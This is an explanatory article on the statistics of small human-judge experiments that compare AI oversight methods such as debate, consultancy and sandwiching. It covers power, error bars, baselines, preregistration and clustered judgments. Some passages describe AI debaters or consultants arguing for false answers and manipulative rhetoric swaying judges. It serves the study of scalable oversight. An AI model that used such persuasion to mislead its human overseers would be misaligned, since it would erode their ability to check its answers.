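# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in small human experiments on AI oversight methods

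## How oversight experiments work and what their error bars mean

An AI oversight method is a procedure meant to help a person judge the output of an AI system that knows more than they do. To compare methods, researchers have human judges answer questions, some with one method and some with another, and count how often the judges pick the right answer. These experiments tend to be small, and an accuracy figure is often based on fewer than a hundred judgments. Two statistical concepts help readers judge how far to trust such a figure. Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. The problem of multiple comparisons is that the chance of at least one false positive grows as researchers run more tests.

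### Why the judges are people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training pushes the model towards sounding true. Scalable oversight is the search for supervision methods that still work when the model is more capable than its supervisors.

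Debate is the best-known proposal. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, each with an incentive to expose the other's false claims. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which depends on the judge as well as the debaters. People defer to machines they believe to be competent (automation bias) and favour evidence for what they already think (confirmation bias). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, treat both as reasons why truthful arguments might fail to win. Theory alone cannot settle whether they do, so researchers run experiments with human judges.

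Many researchers use a second language model as the judge instead of a person, because it costs so little. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed more than 75,000 decisions by language models and 507 by people. Human judgments are slow to collect, so experiments that rely on them usually have small samples. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, started with 650 candidates to find 68 suitable judges, who then spent about eleven minutes on each task. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results.

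### Sandwiching

Testing a method for supervising systems that know more than we do is difficult because somebody has to know whether the judge was right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and a great deal of nonsense, and clinicians check the outcome.

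Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a working experiment and simplified it in two respects. Their participants could chat with the model but could not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with a published answer key took the place of the specialists. The design has one firm requirement, which is that the judges must really lack something. Two of the ten participants scored 84% and 89% without any assistance, far above the others in their groups, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of the analysis because people who can already do the task no longer represent an outmatched supervisor. (That choice has a price, which the team acknowledges: removing the strongest people makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.)

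Researchers create the gap in knowledge in several ways. Michael and colleagues gave a short story to the experts and hid it from the judge. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges only 90 seconds with the story. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective mysteries that the judges knew only through the arguments of two AI debaters. Carro and colleagues hid nothing and relied on obscure subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing, where a strong language model knows more than most members of the public. Hiding a text gives the experimenter tight control over what the judge knows, but it creates a narrower gap than the one that worries people about future systems, which would presumably extend to reasoning and persuasion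 as well.

### One trial from start to finish

The experiment by Michael and colleagues is a good example because its rules are explicit. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and were about science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Each question had four answer options, of which the researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

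The judge reads the question and both answers, then writes down a starting probability for each answer. Since the story is fiction and the judge has not read it, these probabilities are nearly always close to 50%. Two debaters who have read the story then write opening statements at the same time, each defending a randomly assigned answer. A statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation that the software marks as genuine. The judge replies with questions or doubts and gives updated probabilities, then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.

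The judge's score at the end is

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and finishes at 90% on the right answer scores −0.25. The same judge at 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.42, while someone who refuses to engage and says 50% at the outset scores −1. Under this formula a judge gets the best average score by reporting an honest probability, so bluffing does not pay. The judge then learns the correct answer and fills in a questionnaire.

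Comparing methods uses almost none of this detail. Each trial produces one judgment, right or wrong, and the accuracy for a condition is the share of judgments under its rules that were right. In the human debates, accuracy was 84%. Nearly every headline result in this field is a contrast, which is the difference in accuracy between two conditions.

### Consultancy and other baselines

An accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They doubled the consultant's limit to 1,500 characters so that judges would see about the same amount of argument per round in both conditions.

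That makes consultancy a deliberately harsh comparison. Recchia and colleagues chose a milder one, in which participants saw the answer a language model actually gave and knew that the model was right more often than not. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so a judge could reach 75% accuracy by always agreeing with it. A method that lifts judges to 72% would look impressive compared with consultancy, even though they would do better by always agreeing with the model.

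The word "debate" also covers a range of procedures. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters argue for three fixed rounds and the judge reads the transcript. In the paper's interactive version, the judge may also comment after each round. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges written arguments followed by written counter-arguments, and the judges could not question anyone. Two studies of "debate versus baseline" may therefore differ in both the debate and the baseline, so their results can differ for reasons other than chance.

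### What forty judgments can show

Chance still accounts for a good deal. Suppose judges using some oversight method get 30 of 40 questions right, an accuracy of 75%. A fresh set of 40 judgments, from similar people on similar questions, would probably not produce exactly 30 again. The standard error measures how widely such repeated results would typically scatter around the true accuracy. For an observed accuracy p from n independent judgments, the usual estimate is

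SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/40) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, precision is expensive: halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 61.6% to 88.4%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. This simple formula is a little rough for a sample this small, and Wilson's interval, which is more reliable here, runs from 59.8% to 85.8%. With either interval, a score of 30 out of 40 is consistent with both a method that barely helps judges and an excellent one.

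Charts show this uncertainty as error bars, but researchers draw them differently, so the caption is the first thing to read. Rahman and colleagues' accuracy chart uses bars of one standard error on each side, while Carro and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals. For 30 out of 40, the standard-error bar runs from 68.2% to 81.8% and the 95% interval from 61.6% to 88.4%. The standard-error bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, so its shorter length reflects a lower confidence level, not a more precise estimate.

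A p-value is calculated by assuming a null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to reject. If the null hypothesis is that the judges were only guessing, the p-value is the probability that guessing would produce a result at least as far from 50% as the observed one. For 30 correct answers out of 40, p ≈ 0.002, because 40 tosses of a fair coin produce 30 or more heads, or 10 or fewer, about twice in a thousand attempts. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The figure of 0.002 is often misread as the probability that the judges were guessing. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how plausible guessing was before the experiment.

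Beating a coin is a low bar, though. Suppose judges using a rival method get 26 of another 40 questions right, or 65%. The contrast is 10 points. Both accuracies are uncertain, and their uncertainties combine:

SE of the difference = √(0.068² + 0.075²) ≈ 0.102.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +30 points, and a standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.33. The 40 judgments were easily enough to rule out guessing, but not to establish whether the method is better or worse than the alternative.

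A false positive is a significant result when the methods do not differ. With a threshold of 0.05, a sound test produces one in about 5% of such cases. A false negative is a failure to detect a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true accuracies were 75% and 65%, an experiment with 40 judgments per method would have power of about 16%, so roughly five out of six teams running it would find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the method has no effect.

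Some studies in this literature include power calculations. Recchia and colleagues report that their sample gave 85% power to detect a small effect (one fifth of a standard deviation) in the test of whether people assisted by the model outperform the model alone. Carro and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the oversight protocol and the judges' prior beliefs. Each figure applies only to the test it was calculated for, so a study with ample power for its main question can have very little for a subgroup result that later draws attention.

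Published intervals can be read the same way as the invented one. Liu and colleagues estimate that manipulative rhetoric moves judges towards the manipulating side by 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The interval excludes zero, so the result is significant. The size of the effect is still uncertain, and a three-point shift would be a very different problem from a fourteen-point shift for anyone designing a debate system.

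### How large the studies are

The table gives study sizes only. Some cells hold a rate, a duration or a feature of the design in place of a total.

| Study | Judges | Judgments | Questions or source texts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 10, of whom 8 analysed | Not reported; 1,600 by multiplication | 400 questions, 100 per task and condition | With and without the model, on 2 tasks |
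| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 | No total in the main text; 3 per question in each condition | 112 passages in the released data | 3 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 | No total in the main text; 2 per judge on each question | No total in the main text; 10–14 questions per passage | With and without arguments, under 2 incentive schemes |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 413 | About 54 stories in the human debates, from the reported average | 4 |
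| Khan and colleagues | 30 recruited, 21 kept | Over 1,000 hours of judging | 200 questions, each from a different story | Debate, interactive debate, consultancy, no expert |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 896 | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 2 methods, 2 belief groups |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 192 | Estimates before and after talking to the model | Two-option questions; model 75% accurate | 4 |
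| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 369 | 68 dialogues from 4 stories | 9: a baseline, and 4 biases on either side |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 507 | 100 subtopics within 10 topics | 10: 5 protocols, 2 belief groups |

A study's total sample size somewhat overstates the data behind each comparison, which uses only the judgments from the conditions being compared. Michael and colleagues collected 413 judgments, but their headline difference depends on 250 of them, 154 from human debates and 96 from human consultancies. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants, but the three conditions with a single judge had only 80, 92 and 89. With 92 independent judgments and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction.

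The columns also vary independently. Bowman and colleagues analysed eight people, who each answered 200 questions. The 369 participants in the study by Liu and colleagues each judged a single dialogue, and their cases were all built from four stories. Whether 8 judges or 4 stories is the tighter constraint depends on which the researchers want to generalise to, new people or new material.

Three weaknesses can make the headline result of such an experiment fragile. The first is too little data. In the earlier example, one method got 30 of 40 answers right. If its rival gets 22 right, the test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.06, but if the rival gets 21, p ≈ 0.04, so one changed answer can decide whether the result is statistically significant. The second is dependence among the judgments. The formulas above treat every judgment as independent, but answers from the same judge, or about the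 same story, tend to be similar, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their own data do not strictly meet the assumption. The third is the number of comparisons. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons and ten allow forty-five, even before anyone splits the judges by confidence or prior belief, and every test of a difference that does not exist adds another chance of a false positive.

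## Fixing the claim before collecting data

The answer to "Does debate help?" can change, sometimes from yes to no, depending on who the judges are, what they are judging, what debate is compared with and what counts as help. Researchers need to settle these points before collecting data, because those who settle them afterwards can end up choosing whichever version gives a significant result, even without intending to deceive.

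### One quantity

A testable version of the question might be "When adults with no medical training answer two-option questions from surgery exams, how much higher is the share of correct judgments after an AI debate than after seeing only the model's answer?" This wording specifies the populations of judges and questions, the baseline and the outcome.

Defining the population of questions includes specifying the mix of easy and hard ones. Recchia and colleagues found that showing judges arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not accuracy overall. Suppose a method raises judges' accuracy from 30% to 45% when the model is wrong and lowers it from 85% to 82% when the model is right. Overall accuracy then rises by 1.5 points if the model is right on 75% of questions, but falls by 2.1 points if the model is right on 95%. An overall figure therefore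 applies only to question sets with a similar mix.

The choice of outcome also matters, because the same data can support different conclusions about accuracy and confidence. In the same experiment, judges who saw both arguments ended up right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, and the planned test found no significant benefit in accuracy. But the judges who saw both arguments had significantly worse Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Researchers also need a rule for converting probabilities into right and wrong answers. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave no credit to a judge who stayed at exactly 50%, but in their second they gave half credit. Time is a third possible outcome, since a method that adds three points of accuracy but doubles the length of each judgment may not be worth using.

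### What the baseline does to the claim

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, judges were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. The conversation raised the judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the model alone.

The results of Carro and colleagues also depend on which comparison is made. Accuracy in their main debate condition rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a gain of 16.3 points. Accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final accuracies differ by only 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 if the judgments are independent. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to rise. The claim that debate improves on what people believed beforehand is therefore well supported, but it is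 much less certain that debate beats consultancy.

Consultancy is the usual baseline, but Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that it is a poor one. The consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time, so a win for debate shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they often hear only the wrong one. Giving the judge no help is also a weak baseline, particularly when the experimenter has hidden a text from the judge, because any method that passes on some of that text should beat it.

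Letting the expert choose its own side creates the opposite problem. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a procedure in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so this procedure would score very well with no oversight.

Their alternative is the agent score difference,

ASD = log(p_T) − log(p_F),

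where p_T is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the expert argues for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the expert argues for that. A judge who believes an honest expert with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6 produces an ASD of about 0.29. With an expert who is honest half of the time, this judge gives the correct answer an average probability of 60%. With one who is honest 90% of the time, the figure rises to 76%, although the judge has become no better at spotting a lie. The ASD is 0.29 in both cases.

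The argument is stronger than the accompanying experiment, which used 100 maths questions and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the only judge. Consultancy can also be a reasonable choice for studying how judges cope with an expert who may be lying, but its difficulty depends on how well the consultant lies. Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people played the experts (84% to 74%), but less accurate when AI systems did (78% to 80%). They attribute the higher accuracy in AI consultancy at least partly to the AI systems being much worse at arguing for wrong answers.

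Other researchers have changed the baseline instead of the measure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends open consultancy, in which the expert chooses its own side, as a cleaner comparison because the expert never has to defend an answer it would reject. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested open consultancy with language models as judges. When the answers lay in a text the judge could not see, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than a matching form of debate, but debate did much better when the expert had chosen the wrong side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used double consultancy, in which two experts each argue for a different answer without seeing the other's arguments, so comparing it with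 debate isolates the value of rebuttal.

| Baseline | What the judge receives | What a win for debate would show |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the possible answers | The debate conveyed some useful information |
| Consultancy | One expert, usually wrong half of the time | Debate beats advice from an expert who is often defending a falsehood |
| Open consultancy | One expert who chooses a side | Debate beats ordinary advice from the same model |
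| Double consultancy | A separate case for each answer | Rebuttal adds something to hearing both sides |
| Model's answer alone | The model's answer without an argument | The debate adds something to the answer itself |

### The twelve-judge study

An invented experiment makes the remaining choices concrete. Twelve judges each answer the same 60 two-option questions, 20 under debate, 20 under consultancy and 20 with the model's answer alone. No judge sees a question twice. The researchers divide the questions into three sets and rotate the methods:

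| | Questions 1–20 | Questions 21–40 | Questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1–4 | Debate | Consultancy | Model's answer alone |
| Judges 5–8 | Model's answer alone | Debate | Consultancy |
| Judges 9–12 | Consultancy | Model's answer alone | Debate |

Four judges therefore answer each question under each method, which gives 240 judgments per method and 720 in all. Because of the rotation, every set of questions and every judge contributes equally to all three methods, so an easy set or a talented judge does not give one method an advantage. Each judge answers the 60 questions in random order so that fatigue and practice do not build up under a single method.

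The consultant argues for the correct answer in half of each judge's consultancy trials. The model's own answer is right on 36 of the 60 questions, 12 in each set, so a judge who always agrees with it would score 60%. The main contrast is accuracy under debate minus accuracy with the model's answer alone, because the practical question is whether a debate is worth staging when the model's answer is already available. The researchers also report debate minus consultancy as a secondary contrast, for comparison with earlier studies.

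### The smallest difference that would matter

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change a decision. It depends on the benefits and drawbacks of using the method, so researchers can set it without data on how well the method works.

One approach is to ask what else the same money would buy. Suppose a debate takes a judge fifteen minutes and checking the model's answer takes five. For the price of one debate, a laboratory could show the model's answer to three judges and take a majority vote. If each judge is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

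0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.718,

a gain of about 7 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the same misleading answer tends to fool several judges at once. Debate also requires new software and training for the judges, so the researchers in the twelve-judge study decide that they would adopt it only for a gain of at least 10 points. Somebody else might defend 5 or 15. What matters is that the figure has a stated reason behind it and that the researchers write it down before they see any results. It then feeds into the calculation of sample size and, if the result is close to zero, into the margin for calling two methods equivalent.

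In published studies, researchers rarely explain why the effect size they planned for is worth detecting. Recchia and colleagues came closest in their second study, which they sized to detect four more correct answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points. Readers can at least judge whether four more correct answers would matter. Carro and colleagues planned for a medium-sized interaction, using the conventional value of f = 0.25. For right-or-wrong judgments with accuracy near 50%, this corresponds to interaction effects with a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points across the conditions. Using the conventional value does not show that this is the size worth detecting.

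Effect sizes in percentage points are easier to connect to a decision than standardised labels, which can also change meaning between studies. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, each person answered four questions and individual accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points, so a "small" effect of one fifth of a standard deviation was about 4 points. In their second study, each person answered 48 questions and the standard deviation was about 5 points, so the same label would have meant about 1 point.

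A common shortcut is to run a small pilot and plan the main study around the difference it finds. Suppose the pilot matches the earlier example, with 40 judgments per method and true accuracies of 75% and 65%. The standard error is then as large as the true 10-point difference. Roughly one pilot in six would show debate doing no better than the alternative, and researchers might then abandon a useful method. A pilot would need a difference of about 20 points to reach significance, so any significant result in favour of debate would be at least double the true effect, and the average one would be about 25 points. If the researchers then gave the main study 80% power to detect 20 points, it would have only about 29% power to detect the real 10-point difference.

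Pilots are still useful for checking whether the instructions make sense, how long a trial takes and whether the questions work. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in a published set of exam questions this way.

### How flexible analysis produces false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) ran an experiment to show how easily ordinary choices about analysis can produce statistically significant evidence for an impossible claim. Using real participants and real data, they reported in *False-Positive Psychology* that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

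They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, each starting with 20 observations per condition. In each simulation, the researcher could try several analyses and counted the experiment as a success if any gave p below 0.05. A single planned test would have succeeded about 5% of the time.

| Choice left open | False positives | Equivalent in the twelve-judge study |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Reporting accuracy, confidence or a combined score |
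| Ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | Adding judges after a disappointing first look |
| Controlling for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | Adjusting for judges' experience with AI, or splitting by it |
| Three conditions, with freedom to report any pair or a trend across all three | 12.6% | Reporting whichever two methods differ |
| All four together | 60.7% | All four together |

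Checking the data more often raises the false-positive rate further. A simulated researcher who started with 10 observations per condition, tested after each new one, and stopped when the result was significant or each condition had 50 observations found a false effect 22% of the time. These rates come from simulations with independent, normally distributed observations and a researcher who uses every available option, so they do not apply exactly to human judgments of AI debates, but each extra analysis still adds another chance of a false positive.

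Recchia and colleagues recruited judges for their second study in two waves and changed the instructions and pay between them. Across both waves, the research guidelines they were testing made no significant difference to accuracy. In the first wave alone, judges who had the guidelines did significantly worse than those who didn't, 72% against 74% (p = 0.027). A researcher who wanted a significant result could have argued that the change in pay made the waves incomparable and reported only the first. Recchia and colleagues had registered the combined analysis in advance, and they labelled the separate results as exploratory.

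### What a preregistration has to fix

A preregistration is a dated research plan recorded before data collection begins. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recommend it as the only way for researchers to prove that they did not choose their key analyses after seeing the results. Their website, AsPredicted, asks eight questions, including what the main hypothesis is, how the researchers will measure the outcome, which observations they will exclude and what determines the sample size. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses were planned in advance.

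The plan for the twelve-judge study specifies the main contrast as the share of correct judgments with debate minus the share with the model's answer alone. It also states which answer counts when a judge reports exactly 50%. All other comparisons are secondary, and the plan states which of them the researchers will correct together as one family.

Data collection stops when twelve judges have finished, giving 720 judgments, and the methods are not compared before then. If a judge drops out, a replacement completes the full schedule of 60 questions. People do drop out. Recchia and colleagues planned a first wave of 70 and got 67, then enlarged the second wave to reach their registered total of 106. Pilot judgments stay out of the main analysis, whatever they show.

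The plan needs to specify the analysis model just as precisely, including how it handles repeated answers from one judge or about one question, and what the researchers will do if the software cannot fit it. Recchia and colleagues registered detailed models for their first study, but several failed to converge or gave unstable fits. They also had to correct logical errors in the plan. They disclosed the changes and reported simpler models alongside the original ones. For the second study, they specified in advance when they would switch to a simpler model.

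### Exclusions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Exclusions need care in small studies because one person can be a large share of the data. Bowman and colleagues left out the two high scorers, each of whom was one of only five people on their task. One scored 84% alone on exam questions, where the other four averaged 57%. The other scored 89% on reading-comprehension questions with a five-minute limit, where the rest averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

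Excluding people who can already do the task is sound, but Bowman and colleagues based the exclusions on unassisted scores, which they collected last. Participants answered 100questions with the model, then a separate 100 without it. Nothing suggests that the exclusions were chosen to improve the results, but without a rule written in advance, a reader cannot know whether the choice would have been the same if the assisted scores had looked different.

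The effect on the result depends on which comparison is being made. Among the four remaining people on the exam questions, accuracy rose from 57.2% alone to 75.4% with the model, a gain of 18.2 points. If the model had added nothing to the fifth person's 84%, the average gain across all five would have been 14.6 points. On the reading task, the same assumption reduces the gain from 28.2 to 22.6 points, so both gains shrink by a fifth. Adding two people who scored 84% and 89% would strengthen the other main claim, that people with the model beat the model alone.

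Removing the strongest people also does not guarantee that the others lack the relevant knowledge. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that some people answered when they already knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise, which would raise accuracy without any skill at checking its claims. (Harder questions may also simply have led to longer conversations.)

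A rule set in advance could have used a separate screening test. Each candidate would answer 40 questions alone, none of them from the main experiment, and the next candidate would replace anyone who got 27 or more correct. That cutoff is just above the model's best scores of about 66% and 67%. A person whose true accuracy is 84% would almost certainly reach it, while someone at 57% would reach it about 12% of the time. Wrongly excluding that second person would lose the researchers a suitable candidate, but it would not distort the baseline, because the screening answers are not part of the results.

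The cutoff itself has to be in the plan, because other cutoffs are just as easy to defend. One alternative is 57.2%, the model's accuracy when asked the exam questions directly, which was also the average score of the four people who stayed. Applied to their actual scores, that cutoff would have removed at least one more of them unless all four had scored exactly the same. If researchers exclude someone who has already taken part, Simmons and colleagues' 2011 guidelines require them to also report the results with that person included.

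Candidates for the twelve-judge study answer 20 extra two-option questions without help, and those who get 15 or more right do not take part. Someone who guesses every answer has a 2% chance of being excluded, and someone who can already answer 80% of such questions has about an 80% chance.

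## Why many judgments can hold little independent information

The twelve-judge study produces 240 judgments per method, but these come from only twelve people and sixty questions. A judge who is easily persuaded by confident writing has that weakness in all 20 of their debate judgments. A question whose wrong answer sounds better than the right one will mislead most of the judges who see it. Statisticians call this dependence between judgments clustering, and the usual formula for the standard error does not account for it.

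### What one judge's extra answers are worth

Suppose twelve judges answer 15 questions each under a single method, which makes 180 judgments. If all the judges are equally able, the 180 judgments are as good as independent. If every judge is either always right or always wrong, each judge's first answer determines the other 14, so the experiment has only twelve independent observations. Real judges fall between these extremes, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures where. It is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge, and it runs from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second.

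Let σ² be the variance of a single judgment, which is p(1 − p) for accuracy p. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A judge who makes m judgments contributes m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ²:

Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of that judge's average:

Var(average) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

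The part outside the brackets is the variance that m independent judgments would have. The part inside, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Averaging over several judges divides the variance by the number of judges but leaves the design effect unchanged.

With 15 judgments per judge and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7. The 180 judgments then carry as much information about average accuracy as roughly 106 independent ones (180/1.7). At 75% accuracy, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.2 percentage points. At this accuracy, even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, a believable spread for a group of people.

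Extra answers from the same person soon add little information. As m grows, the information in one judge's answers approaches that of 1/ρ independent judgments, which is 20 when ρ = 0.05. If ρ were 0.05 for the four people Bowman and colleagues analysed on each task, their 400 judgments with the model's help would hold about as much information as 67 independent ones.

### Why general skill cancels

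The design effect is appropriate for estimating accuracy under one method or comparing two separate groups of judges. It is misleading in the twelve-judge study because every judge there works under every method.

Suppose one judge's true accuracy is 80% with the model's answer alone and 90% under debate, while another's is 60% and 70%. Debate adds 10 points for each, so replacing one judge with the other would not change the contrast between methods. Adding a third judge, who is right 70% of the time under both methods, would lower it. The uncertainty in the contrast therefore comes from variation in how much judges gain from debate, not from variation in their overall skill. Similarly, a hard question lowers accuracy equally under both methods, so questions add uncertainty only through differences in how much debate helps on them.

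Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the algebra for a range of designs, including rotated ones like that of the twelve-judge study. Applied to right-or-wrong judgments, their result becomes approximately

Var(contrast) ≈ τ_J²/J + τ_Q²/Q + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n.

J is the number of judges, Q the number of questions and n the number of judgments per method. τ_J is the standard deviation of the judges' true gains, and τ_Q is the standard deviation of gains across questions. The two accuracies are p₁ and p₂. The last term is binomial noise, the chance variation in right and wrong answers.

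For the twelve-judge study, assume true accuracies of 70% with the model's answer alone and 80% under debate. Assume also that gains have a standard deviation of 8 points between judges and 15 points between questions. The three terms are then:

| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' gains | 0.08²/12 | 0.00053 |
| Questions' gains | 0.15²/60 | 0.00038 |
| Binomial noise | (0.21 + 0.16)/240 | 0.00154 |
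| Total | | 0.00245 |

Binomial noise alone gives a standard error of 3.9 points, while the total gives 4.95. With the smaller standard error, an observed gain of 10 points would have a 95% interval from about 2 to 18 points and a p-value of 0.011. With the larger one, the interval would run from just above 0 to just below 20, and the p-value would be 0.043. If debate made no difference on average, a test using the smaller standard error would report a significant effect about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

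The formula slightly overstates the standard error because its last term treats all the variation in right and wrong answers as noise. Some of that variation comes from stable differences in skill and difficulty, which cancel out. If the standard deviation were 10 points for skill and 15 for difficulty, correcting for this would lower the standard error from 4.95 to about 4.7.

Having each judge work under both methods is still well worth doing. Suppose instead that six judges used debate and the other six saw only the model's answer, with 40 questions each. Each method would still have 240 judgments, but differences in judges' general skill would no longer cancel out. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect would be 2.95. Before any allowance for questions, the standard error would be 6.7 points, compared with 4.6 points for the original design.

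An analysis can also get the cancellation backwards, by allowing for differences in general skill and difficulty but assuming that everyone gains equally. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) showed with simulations that this common shortcut can produce far too many false positives. (The mixed models that avoid it belong to the analysis stage.)

### Where the standard deviations come from

The values of 8 and 15 points are assumptions, and researchers planning a study will rarely find better published ones. Still, there are reasons to expect gains to vary by roughly this much between questions. The method in the earlier example raises accuracy by 15 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 3 when the model is right. That difference alone would give the gains a standard deviation of about 9 points across the 60 questions. Differences in how well the debaters argue each case would add to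 this variation.

The standard deviation of judges' observed gains overstates how much judges really differ. Each judge answers only 20 questions per method, so chance alone would give the observed gains a standard deviation of nearly 14 points, even if debate helped everyone equally. If the true standard deviation were 8 points, the observed one would be about 16. It is hard to distinguish 14 from 16 with twelve judges, so a small pilot provides little information about how much judges really vary.

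The standard error of the contrast is sensitive to the assumption about how much the judges' gains vary. If those gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 6.2.

### The floor set by twelve judges

Adding questions shrinks the second and third terms of the formula but not the first. With twelve judges whose gains have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error cannot fall below 0.08/√12, or about 2.3 points, however many questions each judge answers. The table uses the same rotation as the twelve-judge study, in which judges answer a third of the questions under each method.

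| Judges | Questions | Judgments per method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 240 | 4.95 |
| 12 | 120 | 480 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 600 | 2,400 | 2.7 |
| 12 | No limit | No limit | 2.3 |
| 24 | 60 | 480 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 60 | 2,400 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 60 | No limit | 1.9 |

A standard error of 2.3 points gives a 95% interval that extends at least 4.5 points on each side of the estimate. Twelve judges could therefore never establish a true gain of 3 points, however many judgments they made, although with enough judgments they could establish a gain of 10. Using only sixty questions also keeps the standard error from falling below 1.9 points, however many judges take part.

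Researchers often forget the second floor. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets, the people or statements being judged. They suspect that researchers think of the number of participants as the only sample size that counts. As a rule of thumb, they suggest enlarging whichever sample is smaller, unless the other one varies much more. (How these limits affect power is a matter for the sample-size calculation.)

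The question floor disappears if each judge gets a separate set of questions. Judd and colleagues show that, for the same number of answers per participant, this is always at least as good statistically as giving everyone the same questions. In the twelve-judge study, it would reduce the standard error from 4.95 to about 4.6 points but require 720 questions instead of 60. Good questions are scarce, and Khan and colleagues had only 200 for all their experiments with people. As a compromise for such cases, Judd and colleagues propose splitting participants into groups, with the same questions for everyone in a group and different questions for each group.

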